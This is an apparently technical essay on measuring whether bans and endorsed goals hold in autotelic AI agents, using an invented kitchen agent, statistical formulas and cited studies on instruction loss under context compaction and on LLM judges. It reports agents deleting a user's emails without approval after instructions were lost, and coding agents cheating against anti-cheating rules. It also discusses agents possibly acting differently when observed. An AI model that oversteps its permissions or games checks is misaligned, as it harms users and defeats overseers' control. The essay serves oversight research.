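According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a hard-coded response to a plain "stop". If so, Yue's messages, which included "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", may have failed because they contained extra words. A stop test should use several wordings, since a test with only the keyword would measure the hard-coded response and not how the agent responds to people.

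Developers can also halt a model from outside. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the company's safeguards from training to release. One of them, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, is a central system for tracking and stopping model workloads. It halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job, and it is designed to stop output even if the system itself goes down. The 35 seconds do not include the time people or monitors take to notice a problem.

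Stopping an agent's output does not remove the goal behind it. If the kitchen agent's owner halts it and later restarts it from a checkpoint, its weights, goal memory and selection probabilities are unchanged, so it may put food in the bin in the next episode.

### What comes back after a ban

Suppose the owner bans "put food in the bin" in some branches but not in the control branches. The invented figures below are shares of the goals the agent proposes, before any filtering.

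| Goals proposed | Before the ban | After, with the ban | After, in control branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording, "put food in the bin" | 6% | 0% | 6% |
| Whole family, in any wording | 8% | 6% | 8% |
| Permitted goals with food in the bin as a subgoal | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Permitted goals that involve the bin but not food | 5% | 1% | 5% |

Compliance is the fraction of the unwanted goals that the ban removed, judged against the control branches:

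$$\text{compliance} = 1 - \frac{P_{\text{banned}}}{P_{\text{control}}}$$

Compliance is $1 - 0/6$, or 100%, when measured by wording, but only $1 - 6/8$, or 25%, when measured by meaning. Other wordings of the goal, such as "throw away the carrot", rose from 2% of proposals before the ban to 6% after it, replacing most of the proposals that the ban removed.

A vetoed goal can return in another form even if the agent isn't trying to evade the veto. The agent's memory still holds dozens of related goals, the generator still reads them, and a filter that matches text lets them through. Absolute Zero can filter forbidden Python modules by name because each module has a fixed name, but kitchen goals have no fixed names.

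The control branches matter because most proposals would comply with any ban by accident. In the banned branches, 94% of proposals have nothing to do with putting food in the bin, which sounds excellent until one notices that the figure is 92% without the ban. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, make the same kind of correction when they test whether language models still follow a user's rule after summarising a long conversation:

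$$\text{ER} = \frac{\bar{c}_{\text{comp}} - \bar{c}_{\text{full}}}{\bar{c}_{\text{ub}} - \bar{c}_{\text{full}}}$$

ER stands for effective retention. $\bar{c}_{\text{comp}}$ is the compliance rate after summarising, $\bar{c}_{\text{full}}$ is the rate for a model that never saw the rule, and $\bar{c}_{\text{ub}}$ is the rate when the rule is repeated right before the test. With rates of 94%, 92% and 100% respectively, the kitchen agent again scores 25%.

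The third row of the table includes banned goals that appear as subgoals of permitted ones. "Clear the table" is harmless, but the generator may split it into subgoals that include scraping the potatoes into the bin. To find these cases, the owner has to search the record of subgoals as well as the list of main goals. When they are counted, 9% of proposals break the ban, against 10% in the control branches, and compliance drops to 10%. OpenAI describes a related problem with models that work unsupervised for hours or days, where monitoring individual actions is not enough to track the intent of the whole sequence. In the kitchen, a banned goal may be split into steps that each look harmless, or it may be one step of a larger goal that looks harmless.

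The last row shows that the ban also suppressed permitted goals. Emptying the bin and throwing away packaging were always allowed, but these goals fell from 5% to 1%. The ban removed 80% of the permitted goals involving the bin and only a quarter of the forbidden ones, presumably because the generator learned to avoid the word "bin" rather than the forbidden act. An owner who looked only at the first row would conclude that the ban had fully worked.

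All these counts are of goals the agent proposes. The log of gradient updates would show whether the agent is still learning from stored episodes in which food went into the bin. If it is, the owner may have to delete those episodes.

### Deciding which goals the ban covers

The family's 6% depends on which goals count as the same as the banned one. It is safest to write the rule for this before seeing any results and to base it on outcomes, for example "any goal whose success leaves edible food in the bin". The rule should also cover borderline cases, perhaps by allowing peelings but not a potato that fell on the floor.

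The next step is to embed every goal and compare it with several wordings of the ban. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which for embeddings $u$ and $v$ is

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity between two goals' embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. It is good for finding possible violations, but I wouldn't use it to decide whether a goal breaks the rule. If the banned goal is "put the potato in the bin", then "take the potato out of the bin" probably scores very close to it despite meaning the opposite, while "get rid of the leftovers" scores lower and may well break the rule.

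People therefore need to label a sample of goals from both sides of the cut-off, without knowing which branch each goal came from. Labelling only the goals above the cut-off would not reveal the forbidden goals below it. Suppose 600 of 10,000 proposals lie above the cut-off, and 90% of the sample from this group breaks the ban. This suggests that about 540 of the 600 are forbidden. If 1% of the sample from below the cut-off also breaks the ban, that adds about 94 of the remaining 9,400 proposals. The family then has about 634 members, and the cut-off misses about 15% of them.

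Each condition also needs its own sample, because the ban changes how the agent words its goals. Before the ban, most goals in the family mention the bin. Afterwards, the remaining ones use phrases like "throw away" or "get rid of", which are further from the banned wording. A cut-off tuned on the old goals will miss more of the family in the banned branches than in the controls, which makes the ban look more effective than it was.

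A language model can label the remaining goals once its labels agree well enough with the people's, but the results depend on which model is used. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured the share of users' instructions that coding agents lost when they summarised their own history. The share was 19% according to one judge and 24.5% according to a judge from a different model family. That gap of 5.5 percentage points is larger than the two-point fall in the kitchen agent's goal family, so the owner should at least use the same judge for every branch.

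With a simulator, one can count the episodes that end with food in the bin, a check that doesn't depend on language. Random actions will put some there anyway, so this count also needs to be compared with the control branches. It can't replace the labels, because a proposal has no outcome until the agent attempts it.

### Goals that should never be reached even once

A ban usually comes after the agent has already pursued the goal. The kitchen agent had put food in the bin many times before its owner objected, but an agent should not pursue some goals, such as starting a fire, even once.

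Ecoffet and colleagues proposed a benchmark for this problem called selective discovery. The search algorithm receives two lists of niches, or kinds of solution, and must find high-scoring solutions for the niches on the first list without ever finding one for any niche on the second. They suggest building the benchmark on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides the possible solutions into cells and keeps the best one found in each. The experimenter steers by choosing which cells' solutions the algorithm copies and varies, and could use the niches' meanings to keep the search away from the forbidden ones. In a simpler version, the algorithm must discover as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

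The first version allows a clumsy, low-scoring solution in a forbidden niche, so it tests whether the search becomes good at something forbidden. Under the second version, a single crash counts as a failure, however incompetent. The second is clearly the right standard for fires, though the first might be enough for picking locks.

For the kitchen agent, the owner could list twenty wanted families and three forbidden ones. The owner would then report how many wanted families the agent reaches, say, 80% success in, how many forbidden families it ever achieved, and the episode in which it first achieved one. The first number is needed because an agent that does nothing would also avoid the forbidden goals. The owner should run the test in a simulator, because the agent fails only by actually starting a fire.

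Ecoffet and colleagues also ask what resources it would take to guarantee safety at a given level of confidence. By a standard approximation, if $n$ independent episodes contain no forbidden outcome, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about $3/n$. After 10,000 clean episodes, the true rate could still be 0.03%, which would mean about 30 fires in the next 100,000 episodes. If the agent has since learned to use the oven, the count has to start again.

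### Why a ban needs more than one test

Yue's instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent running out of room replaces its history with a summary, and Yue concluded that the summary had left the instruction out. That explanation is plausible but rests on one person's account. Yue had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she found in the agent's files beforehand, but she said she might have missed something, in replies that appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

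Wang and colleagues recreated the situation 100 times with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The agent never deleted emails without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the instruction was lost. Losing the text was evidently the main problem but not the only one, because the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions when the researchers repeated the instruction after compaction.

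A single test can easily mislead. In 47 of the 75 sessions that had lost the instruction, the agent happened not to delete anything, so an observer would have concluded that the rule was still in force. At that rate, one test misses a lost rule 63% of the time, while ten independent tests would all miss it less than 1% of the time.

Short tests can also mislead, because a ban that holds in a brief trial, as Yue's did, may not hold in a long run. Wang and colleagues compared summarising methods and found that an average of 17% of users' rules survived. In one set of tool-use transcripts, the best methods kept about 90% of the rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but at 100,000 tokens gpt-oss-120b kept 36% with the better of two summary prompts.

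The losses also accumulate over successive summaries. Salle and colleagues gave coding agents three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet, and checked which rules were missing from the summary after each compaction. On average, 0.9 of the three were missing after the first compaction, 1.9 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth, though few runs lasted that long. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule cannot be recovered. Models differed greatly, with summaries missing an average of 0.51 rules for Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. However, missing rules did not explain why agents started cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

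Agents seem to lose bans more easily than requests. In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone, but only 6.2% of those about what to build. Their explanation is that an agent can recover what it is building from its own files, whereas a prohibition often exists only in the conversation. If this carries over to autotelic agents, an injected goal will tend to outlast a ban, because practicing the goal leaves traces in memory and a successful ban leaves none. The half-life of one is therefore not a reliable predictor of the half-life of the other.

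The kitchen agent could lose a ban without summarising anything. If its owner stores the ban as one of 9,000 entries in the goal memory, and each prompt includes 60 entries chosen at random, the ban will appear in fewer than 1% of prompts. Wang and colleagues kept rules in a separate list and attached it after every summary. More than 90% of the rules survived, and compliance rose to 93–96%. For the kitchen agent, that would mean writing the ban into every prompt the generator receives.

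Even then, the ban needs retesting after any change that could undo it, such as a memory clean-up, a new version of the language model or a newly learned skill. Between those changes, tests at widening intervals, say 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 episodes after the ban, would show roughly when it lapsed. Each round should include situations that invite the banned goal, like a plate of leftovers beside an open bin, and should look like ordinary training in case the agent behaves differently when observed.

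## Estimating how much training goes to goals that people endorse

A kitchen agent could take up every request and obey every ban, yet spend most of its time on something its owner never thought to mention, such as stacking saucepans. The endorsed share of its training would catch this:

$$E = \frac{\sum_g u(g)\,a(g)}{\sum_g u(g)}$$

Here $u(g)$ is the amount of training that goal $g$ received, and $a(g)$ is 1 if people endorse the goal and 0 if they don't. The definition of endorsement and the method of counting training can each change the result a lot. The statistical methods for estimating $E$ come from opinion polling and epidemiology, and using them on autotelic agents is a proposal rather than established practice.

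### What counts as endorsed

People can write a list of approved goals before the run. Such a list is easy to apply, but an open-ended agent soon generates goals that aren't on it. LMA3, for example, produced about 9,000 goal descriptions, compared with 69 hand-written test goals. Counting every unlisted goal as rejected would be misleading. Suppose 30% of the invented kitchen agent's training goes to approved goals, 10% to forbidden ones and 60% to goals on neither list. From the lists alone, we can conclude only that the endorsed share is between 30% and 90%.

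Alternatively, people can inspect the goals that the agent produced. At one minute per goal, 9,000 goals would take 150 hours, so they would normally inspect a sample. They need to see each goal's subgoals, and preferably a recording of one attempt, because their judgment can depend on how the agent pursues the goal. For example, "Warm up the kitchen" sounds harmless, but the subgoals may show that the agent does it by leaving the oven door open.

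A language model can also predict which goals people would approve of. This takes little enough compute to cover the whole log, but until someone checks the predictions against real people's judgments, the result only measures what the model thinks people would approve of.

People can approve of a goal but not of how often an agent pursues it. If an agent makes 5,000 omelettes for an owner who likes them, the endorsed share is 100%, even though the owner may not want that many. A human-written reference distribution is a better test of whether the amounts are right because it includes proportions.

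The rule also has to specify whose approval counts. It could include the flatmate's as well as the owner's, since the flatmate has to live with the smell of frying. Suppose the owner, the flatmate and the landlord each label every goal. Goals that all three approve take up 60% of training, goals that two approve take up 20%, goals that one approves take up 10%, and goals that nobody approves take up the remaining 10%. The endorsed share is then 60% if approval must be unanimous, 80% if a majority is enough, and 90% if one person is enough. Storing each person's label, including any "can't tell" answers, rather than only the majority verdict lets anyone recompute the share under a different rule. Some objections should override a vote. If the flatmate is allergic to peanuts, cooking satay shouldn't count as an endorsed goal even if the other two approve it.

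### The choice of denominator

The kitchen agent's log contains 1,000 goals, of which people endorse 800. The agent practiced each endorsed goal for 50 steps, in ten attempts of five steps, and each of the other 200 for 400 steps, in 16 attempts of 25. It also replays stored episodes of difficult goals more often, so most of its gradient updates come from the unendorsed goals. To estimate compute, we assume that the language-model calls in one episode use as much compute as one gradient update, and that everything else uses none. All of these figures are invented.

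| Counted by | Endorsed goals | Other goals | Endorsed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | 800 | 200 | 80% |
| Episodes | 8,000 | 3,200 | 71% |
| Steps | 40,000 | 80,000 | 33% |
| Gradient updates | 10,000 | 40,000 | 20% |
| Compute | 18,000 | 43,200 | 29% |

A developer could truthfully report that people endorse 80% of the agent's goals even if 80% of its learning goes to the other 20%.

Counting goals shows which goals the agent has generated, which is rarely what people are worried about. Counting episodes shows which goals it chooses to pursue. Counting steps matters most when the practice itself has consequences, as it would for a robot in a real kitchen. For an agent that trains a network, counting gradient updates comes closest to measuring how training changes the agent, though updates vary in size. Compute measures how much of the training budget went to goals that people endorse.

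The choice of what to count matters less for some designs. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) describes a system that invents tasks for a simulated robot and trains on each for about an hour with two graphics processors. Apart from retries, counting trained tasks is therefore nearly the same as counting compute. LMA3 has no gradient updates to count, and its episodes all last 25 steps, so counting episodes gives the same share as counting steps.

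Some episodes include practice at both endorsed and unendorsed goals. If the owner approves of clearing the table but not of scraping potatoes into the bin along the way, it is fairest to count each step toward the subgoal it served.

### How many labels people have to supply

If the true share is around $p$, the number of randomly drawn labels needed for a margin of error $m$ at 95% confidence is

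$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a share of 80% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives 683 labels. With no prior estimate of the share, it is safer to plan for 50%, which requires 1,068 labels for the same margin. A one-point margin around 80% requires 6,147. Comparing two branches requires more labels per branch than measuring one to the same margin, because with 683 labels in each, the difference between them has a margin of about 4.2 points.

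The simplest way to estimate the share of steps is to draw steps at random from the log and label the goal that each one served. A heavily practised goal will come up repeatedly, but people only have to label it once. A random sample from the list of goals estimates the share of goals instead, so in the example above it would give 80%, which is the wrong figure for steps.

Stratified sampling usually gets more from the same effort. The owner sorts the goals into groups by how much training they used, samples each group separately and then weights the results by each group's share of training. Here is a larger invented log, with 9,000 goals:

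| Group | Goals | Share of steps | Goals labelled | Endorsed, of those labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most practised | 100 | 50% | 100 | 90% |
| Middle | 900 | 30% | 200 | 70% |
| Rarely practised | 8,000 | 20% | 200 | 40% |

If $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of steps and $\hat{p}_h$ is the endorsed fraction of its labelled goals, the estimate is

$$\hat{E} = \sum_h W_h\,\hat{p}_h = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.74$$

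An unweighted average of the 500 labels would be 62%, which is neither the share of steps nor the share of goals (about 44%). The weighted estimate has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, compared with 3.8 for 500 steps drawn at random, mainly because the owner has labelled every goal in the group that accounts for half the steps. This calculation assumes that goals within a group had similar amounts of practice. If they differ a lot, each label should be weighted by its goal's number of steps.

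A sample big enough to estimate the share can still miss rare but dangerous behavior. If the agent spends 0.1% of its steps on lighting fires, 683 randomly drawn steps have about a 50% chance of including none of them.

### Correcting a judge's mistakes

A model judge can label every goal in the log, but it will make mistakes, and they don't cancel out. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the fraction of endorsed goals that it approves, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the fraction of unendorsed goals that it rejects. If the true endorsed share is $\theta$, the judge will report

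$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Suppose both rates are 0.91, as they were for LMA3's success detector. If the true share is 80%, the judge correctly approves 72.8% of all practice and wrongly approves another 1.8%, so the estimated share is 74.6%. The estimate is biased towards 50% here because more practice goes to endorsed goals, which the judge can wrongly reject, than to unendorsed goals, which it can wrongly approve.

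*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves the equation for $\theta$, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} - (1 - \hat{q}_0)}{\hat{q}_1 - (1 - \hat{q}_0)}$$

With the numbers above, $(0.746 - 0.09)/(0.91 - 0.09)$ recovers 80%. In practice, people have to estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ by labelling some of the goals the judge labelled, which adds uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a way to divide the human labels between positive and negative cases that shortens the interval.

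*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI peer reviewers, is a good example of the whole procedure. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, for a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers then corrected its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, and redrew both rates 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. Because sensitivity was measured on only 70 pairs, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.93.

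The correction fails when $q_0 + q_1$ is close to 1. The judge's approvals then carry almost no information, and dividing by a number near zero magnifies small errors. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds that the formula assumes a judge that does better than random guessing. Raw agreement with people is the wrong figure to report for a judge, because a useless judge can still agree with them often. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), models and people agreed very often on whether images were interesting, but both called almost all of them interesting. If people approve 95% of an agent's goals, a judge that approves 95% of them at random will agree with the people about 90% of the time. Its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.05, so the denominator of the correction is zero.

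The formula also fails if the judge's error rates differ between the goals that people labelled and the goals it is labelling now. The peer-review study lists constant error rates as an assumption. That assumption is much less safe for an agent that keeps inventing goals, because a judge that was accurate about boiling and chopping may be poor at judging new goals. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result. If the judge in the example approved 95% of practice, the corrected share would be 105%, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong.

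Prediction-powered inference avoids this assumption. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them. In the version called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) compares with the older formula, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{Y}_{\text{cal}} + \lambda\,(\hat{p}_{\text{test}} - \hat{p}_{\text{cal}})$$

$\bar{Y}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of goals that people endorse in their sample, $\hat{p}_{\text{cal}}$ is the share the judge approves in that sample, and $\hat{p}_{\text{test}}$ is the share it approves in the rest of the log. Suppose people endorse 79% of a sample of 200 and the judge approves 72% of it, but 74.6% of the rest. The sample apparently has slightly too few goals the judge approves, so the estimate should go up. With $\lambda = 0.7$, it rises to 80.8%.

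PPI++ chooses the multiplier $\lambda$ to reduce variance. For a judge no better than chance, $\lambda$ is near zero, which leaves the human estimate roughly unchanged. For the judge with 0.91 on both rates, and a log so long that only the 200 human labels limit precision, the margin of error around an estimate of 80% would be roughly 5.5 points from the human labels alone, 4.8 with the Rogan–Gladen correction and 3.6 with PPI++. With PPI++, the judge makes 200 human labels as informative as about 460, which is useful but far from replacing the people who label.

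The older formula has one advantage, which is that an experimenter can in principle reuse the judge's error rates on another agent, provided that the judge makes the same mistakes there. PPI++ needs a fresh random sample of human labels from every log it measures, but people should be collecting that sample anyway for an agent whose goals keep changing. Both methods should also use the chosen denominator, goals or steps, throughout, because a judge that is right about short goals and wrong about long ones will look far more accurate when measured by goals than by steps.

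### How well models judge what interests people

We don't yet know how large a judge's errors would be when judging whether people endorse a goal. The closest evidence is about whether tasks are interesting, because several open-ended systems already use a language model to judge that.

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) trained agents in Crafter, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft. They treated 15 tasks as interesting and added 90 dull variations, such as "collect 7 wood", along with 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. GPT-3 classified tasks as interesting or boring, and the system multiplied the boring tasks' selection weights by 0.001. If all 105 achievable tasks showed equal learning progress, the interesting ones would receive 14% of the practice without this reweighting and over 99% if GPT-3 classified every task correctly.

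Zhang and colleagues checked GPT-3's choices against an "oracle", their own list of interesting tasks. Agents trained with GPT-3 did almost exactly as well as agents trained with the oracle, and practised similar tasks. No outside raters took part, so the result shows agreement only with the researchers. The researchers had also given GPT-3 some of their judgements in the prompt, through worked examples in which repeats of a mastered task counted as uninteresting.

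The two disagreed when Zhang and colleagues added synonyms. GPT-3 labelled "gather wood" boring for an agent that could already "collect wood". But the agent had no prior knowledge of English, so it had to learn the two commands separately. Adding this fact to the prompt raised the number of tasks the agent learned from 307 to 393, compared with 389 using the oracle. A person labelling goals from their wording alone could easily make the same mistake.

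*OMNI-EPIC* reports that its automatic checks agreed with 50 human participants 72.7% of the time on whether the robot had completed its task. That figure doesn't measure whether people found the tasks interesting. GPT-4o judged interest by comparing each new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive, and a task could qualify by being novel, useful or fun to watch. In one published run, it rejected one of 23 tasks. *OMNI-EPIC* also reports that every task the agents learned counted as interesting, which is expected because the system never trained on a task that GPT-4o had rejected.

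A later study, *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), asked 63 crowdworkers and 12 language models to rate school competition maths problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty. It compared the average ratings for each problem using $R^2$, the share of the variation in one set of averages that the other can account for. $R^2$ ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78 between models and people, and was 0.72 between two random halves of the human group. The best models therefore predicted average human ratings about as well as other people's ratings did. With only 18 problems, the differences between models are less certain than they look.

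The models were much worse at reproducing disagreement. Mishra and colleagues measured how many points, on average, one would have to move a model's ratings of a problem to match the spread of the human ones. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The closest model, Mistral 7B, was 12.4 points from the human ratings, and the others were between 15.6 and 21.9 points away. A pool of four models did about as well as the human halves, though the researchers had searched through every possible combination to find it. (When they picked the pool on some problems and tested it on others, the distance stayed about the same.)

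Models also confused interest with difficulty. The $R^2$ between a person's interest and difficulty ratings averaged 0.47, while for reasoning models it was consistently 0.9 or more. A model that judged kitchen goals this way would approve of cooking a five-course dinner but give wiping the counter a low rating because it is easy.

### When models choose goals for themselves

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compares what people and models choose to practise. The data on 175 people came from an earlier experiment, in which each person played an alchemist's apprentice and brewed potions by guessing their recipes. Each recipe was an ordered sequence of two or four ingredients, and knowing some recipes helped with others. After 12 practice turns with assigned potions, players had 144 turns in which they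 chose which of six potions to brew, followed by a surprise test on all six. They earned nothing extra for learning a recipe.

Five models each played a text version 50 times. One of them, Centaur, is fine-tuned on psychology experiments, and the other four are general-purpose. The table gives averages over players or runs, plus the median for easy goals.

| | Repeated the previous goal | Chose a two-ingredient goal (median) | Entropy of goals |
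|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 61% (63%) | 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% (62%) | 1.51 |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 93% (100%) | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 62% (100%) | 0.12 |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 88% (100%) | 0.20 |
| Centaur | 35% | 63% (66%) | 1.41 |

Entropy is highest, at 1.79, when a player chooses all six goals equally often. Its exponential, as with the Hill numbers for LMA3, gives the number of equally chosen goals that would be just as varied, which was about 5.3 for people and 1.1 for GPT-5. GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and brewed it for the rest of the session. It was right on 87% of its free-choice turns, compared with 40% for people, but scored 22% on the surprise test, compared with 64% for people.

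The preference for easy goals is less clear-cut than the repetition. In the version of the game that Molinaro and colleagues print, four of the six potions need only two ingredients, so random choice would pick an easy potion 67% of the time. People picked easy potions slightly less often than that, while GPT-5 and Qwen3 picked them far more often. Claude's average matches the human one, but only because most of its runs stuck to an easy potion and the rest to a hard one. The potion it chose most often was always the first on the list.

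Instructions to behave like the student participants did little to make models repeat goals at a more human rate. GPT-5 and Qwen3 repeated themselves as much as before, and Gemini, which had almost exactly matched people's rate of repetition, fell to 33%. Asking models to reason step by step made Qwen3 less repetitive (69%) and GPT-5 slightly more repetitive (98%). GPT-5.4 still repeated its goal 84% of the time when it played through the same kind of web page as the human participants. Replacing the potions with acrobatic moves or invented words didn't change the conclusions either.

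In a second game, players had to decide when to give up on a half-filled fishing net. Gemini and Qwen3 persisted about as long as people did. GPT-5 persisted longer, Centaur gave up too soon, and Claude changed its goal in only 10 of 40 runs. Molinaro and colleagues note that the human data for this game were public, so Gemini may have trained on them.

They also caution that newer models may behave differently, that results from a controlled game with six goals need confirming in realistic settings, and that they didn't look at the models' internal workings. They don't think matching people is always desirable. For instance, the persistence in the fishing game is a well-known human error.

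The study is strong evidence against assuming that a goal generator built on a language model will practise what a person would. It is weaker evidence about language models as judges, because a model that is poor at choosing potions could still be good at predicting whether someone else would approve of them. People's own choices also aren't the same as endorsements, since someone might approve of an agent practising a potion that they would find tedious themselves.

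### What a model judge may be used for

On this evidence, a model judge can supplement human labels but shouldn't replace them. The kitchen agent's owner could label a random sample of the log by hand, have the judge label the whole log, and combine the two sets of labels with PPI++. The owner would need a new hand-labeled sample for each stretch of training and each branch, because the judge's mistakes may differ between them.

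A judge can also help choose which goals people inspect. If it approves 90% of practice, the owner could oversample goals from the remaining 10%, then weight the results back down, as with groups based on training use. People would then find more unendorsed goals per hour of work, including rare ones that a simple random sample would probably miss.

A single model shouldn't replace a panel when people disagree, because single models reproduced the spread of human ratings poorly. If the rule requires the owner, the flatmate and the landlord to agree, asking one model three times is likely to overstate how often they agree.

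The judge that measures the endorsed share should also be a different model from any judge that filters the agent's goals. Otherwise the share will be close to 100% whatever people think, and an agent that trains against the filter may learn to propose goals that pass it but that people don't endorse. Even two different models can make the same mistakes, so the sample of goals that people check has to include some that both models approve.

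## Measuring how the distribution of goals shifts over time

The endorsed share of an agent's training can stay at 80% for months while the goals themselves change completely. To measure that change, an analyst represents the goals in a comparable form, divides the log into windows, and computes a distance between windows. The analyst then tests whether the distance is larger than chance would produce, locates the change, and reads sample goals from the part of the distribution that changed.

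Suppose the owner of the hypothetical kitchen agent sorts the goals it has practised into three families. One family, inspecting, includes goals such as checking that the fridge is shut or counting the spoons.

| Goal family | Early window | Late window |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 50% | 20% |
| Tidying | 30% | 30% |
| Inspecting | 20% | 50% |

The total variation distance between the two windows is 0.30, because 30% of practice has moved from cooking to inspecting.

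### Representing the goals

A change in goals can be detected only if the representation distinguishes the old goals from the new ones. Verb stems, as used for LMA3, take almost no effort to extract, but they would miss a shift from "put the knife in the drawer" to "put the knife in the toaster" because both goals use the verb "put".

Categories written by people are easier to interpret, but an open-ended agent will eventually pursue goals that don't fit them. When the owner adds a category, someone has to relabel the whole log. Otherwise, goals of that kind will seem to start on the day the owner added the category, even if the agent pursued them earlier.

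Software can also find the categories. *Search Self-play* (2025) describes a search agent that trains on questions it writes itself. The paper sorts these questions with latent Dirichlet allocation, which infers topics from words that tend to occur together. The mix of topics stayed balanced throughout training, but a language model rated the questions as steadily harder, a change that topics alone would not have shown.

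Embeddings need no categories and can represent goals that nobody anticipated, but the encoder must stay fixed. MAGELLAN learns its own goal embedding as it trains. When Gaven and colleagues plotted this embedding over time, the goals had no visible structure at first. By the time the agent could grow herbivores, the three types of goal it had mastered formed separate clusters. Because the same goal has different coordinates early and late in training, a distance computed from those coordinates would mix changes in the agent's goals with changes in its knowledge.

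Questions that a model generates can become more varied in wording but less varied in the reasoning they require. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, found this in R-Zero, which trains a language model on maths questions it writes itself. R-Zero penalises questions in the same batch that share too much wording, and this penalty fell during training even as more and more of the questions required the same reasoning. To measure reasoning, they had a model translate each question into a short Python program that solves it, with generic variable names, and then embedded the programs. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits can yield nearly the same program as one about cars and wheels.

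They also used GPT-4o to check whether each new question was equivalent to any of the three nearest earlier questions. The share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% in R-Zero and fell from 59% to 53% in their own system, which penalises similar programs. These checks are better evidence for their system than its program-similarity score, because training directly targeted that score.

In CookingWorld, the equivalent of a program is the sequence of actions that achieves a goal. LMA3 already stores one for each goal it has achieved, and Colas and colleagues list only 143 possible actions, so the sequences should be easy to compare. Goals the agent has never achieved have no stored sequence, so the analyst would still need to represent those by their wording.

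### Cutting the log into windows

Windows with few goals inflate the measured distance, so each window should contain the same number of goals. Unequal counts may have confused a comparison in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. The researchers split each agent's posts into an early and a late half, averaged the embeddings in each, and computed the cosine distance between the averages. Agents with more posts showed less drift. As the researchers suggest, frequent posters may well have settled into a persona, but the researchers also note that the apparent drift of less active agents may come from small samples. Agents needed only ten posts to be included, so some averages covered just five.

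Windows also shouldn't overlap, since shared goals make them look alike and invalidate the usual tests. It's best to set the boundaries before seeing any results, and to start a new window at known events such as a change of prompt or language model.

### Distances between shares

For goals in families, the main alternative to total variation is Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$:

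$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g P(g)\log_2\frac{P(g)}{M(g)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_g Q(g)\log_2\frac{Q(g)}{M(g)}$$

Suppose we flip a coin to choose one of the two windows, then draw a goal from it. The divergence is the average information, in bits, that knowing the goal's family gives about which window it came from. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no family in common.

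In the kitchen, $M$ is 35% cooking, 30% tidying and 35% inspecting, and the divergence is about 0.096 bits. This value is not directly comparable with the total variation distance of 0.30 because the two measures use different scales. When both windows contain all three families, a single goal gives little information about which window it came from.

Jensen–Shannon divergence suits open-ended agents because it compares $P$ and $Q$ with their average, so it stays finite when the agent invents a family that the early window lacks. The better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence compares $Q$ directly with $P$ and becomes infinite in that case.

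The measure needs enough goals per family because sampling alone can make an unchanged agent appear to shift. With $K$ families and $n$ independent goals in each window, this apparent shift averages about $(K-1)/(4n\ln 2)$ bits. For 20 families, that is 0.014 bits with 500 goals per window and 0.14 bits with 50, which is more than the kitchen agent's real shift.

### Distances between embeddings

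Total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence treat all families as equally different. A move from soup to stew counts as much as a move from soup to arson. Wasserstein distance takes similarity into account by asking how far goals have to travel:

$$W_1(P, Q) = \min_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

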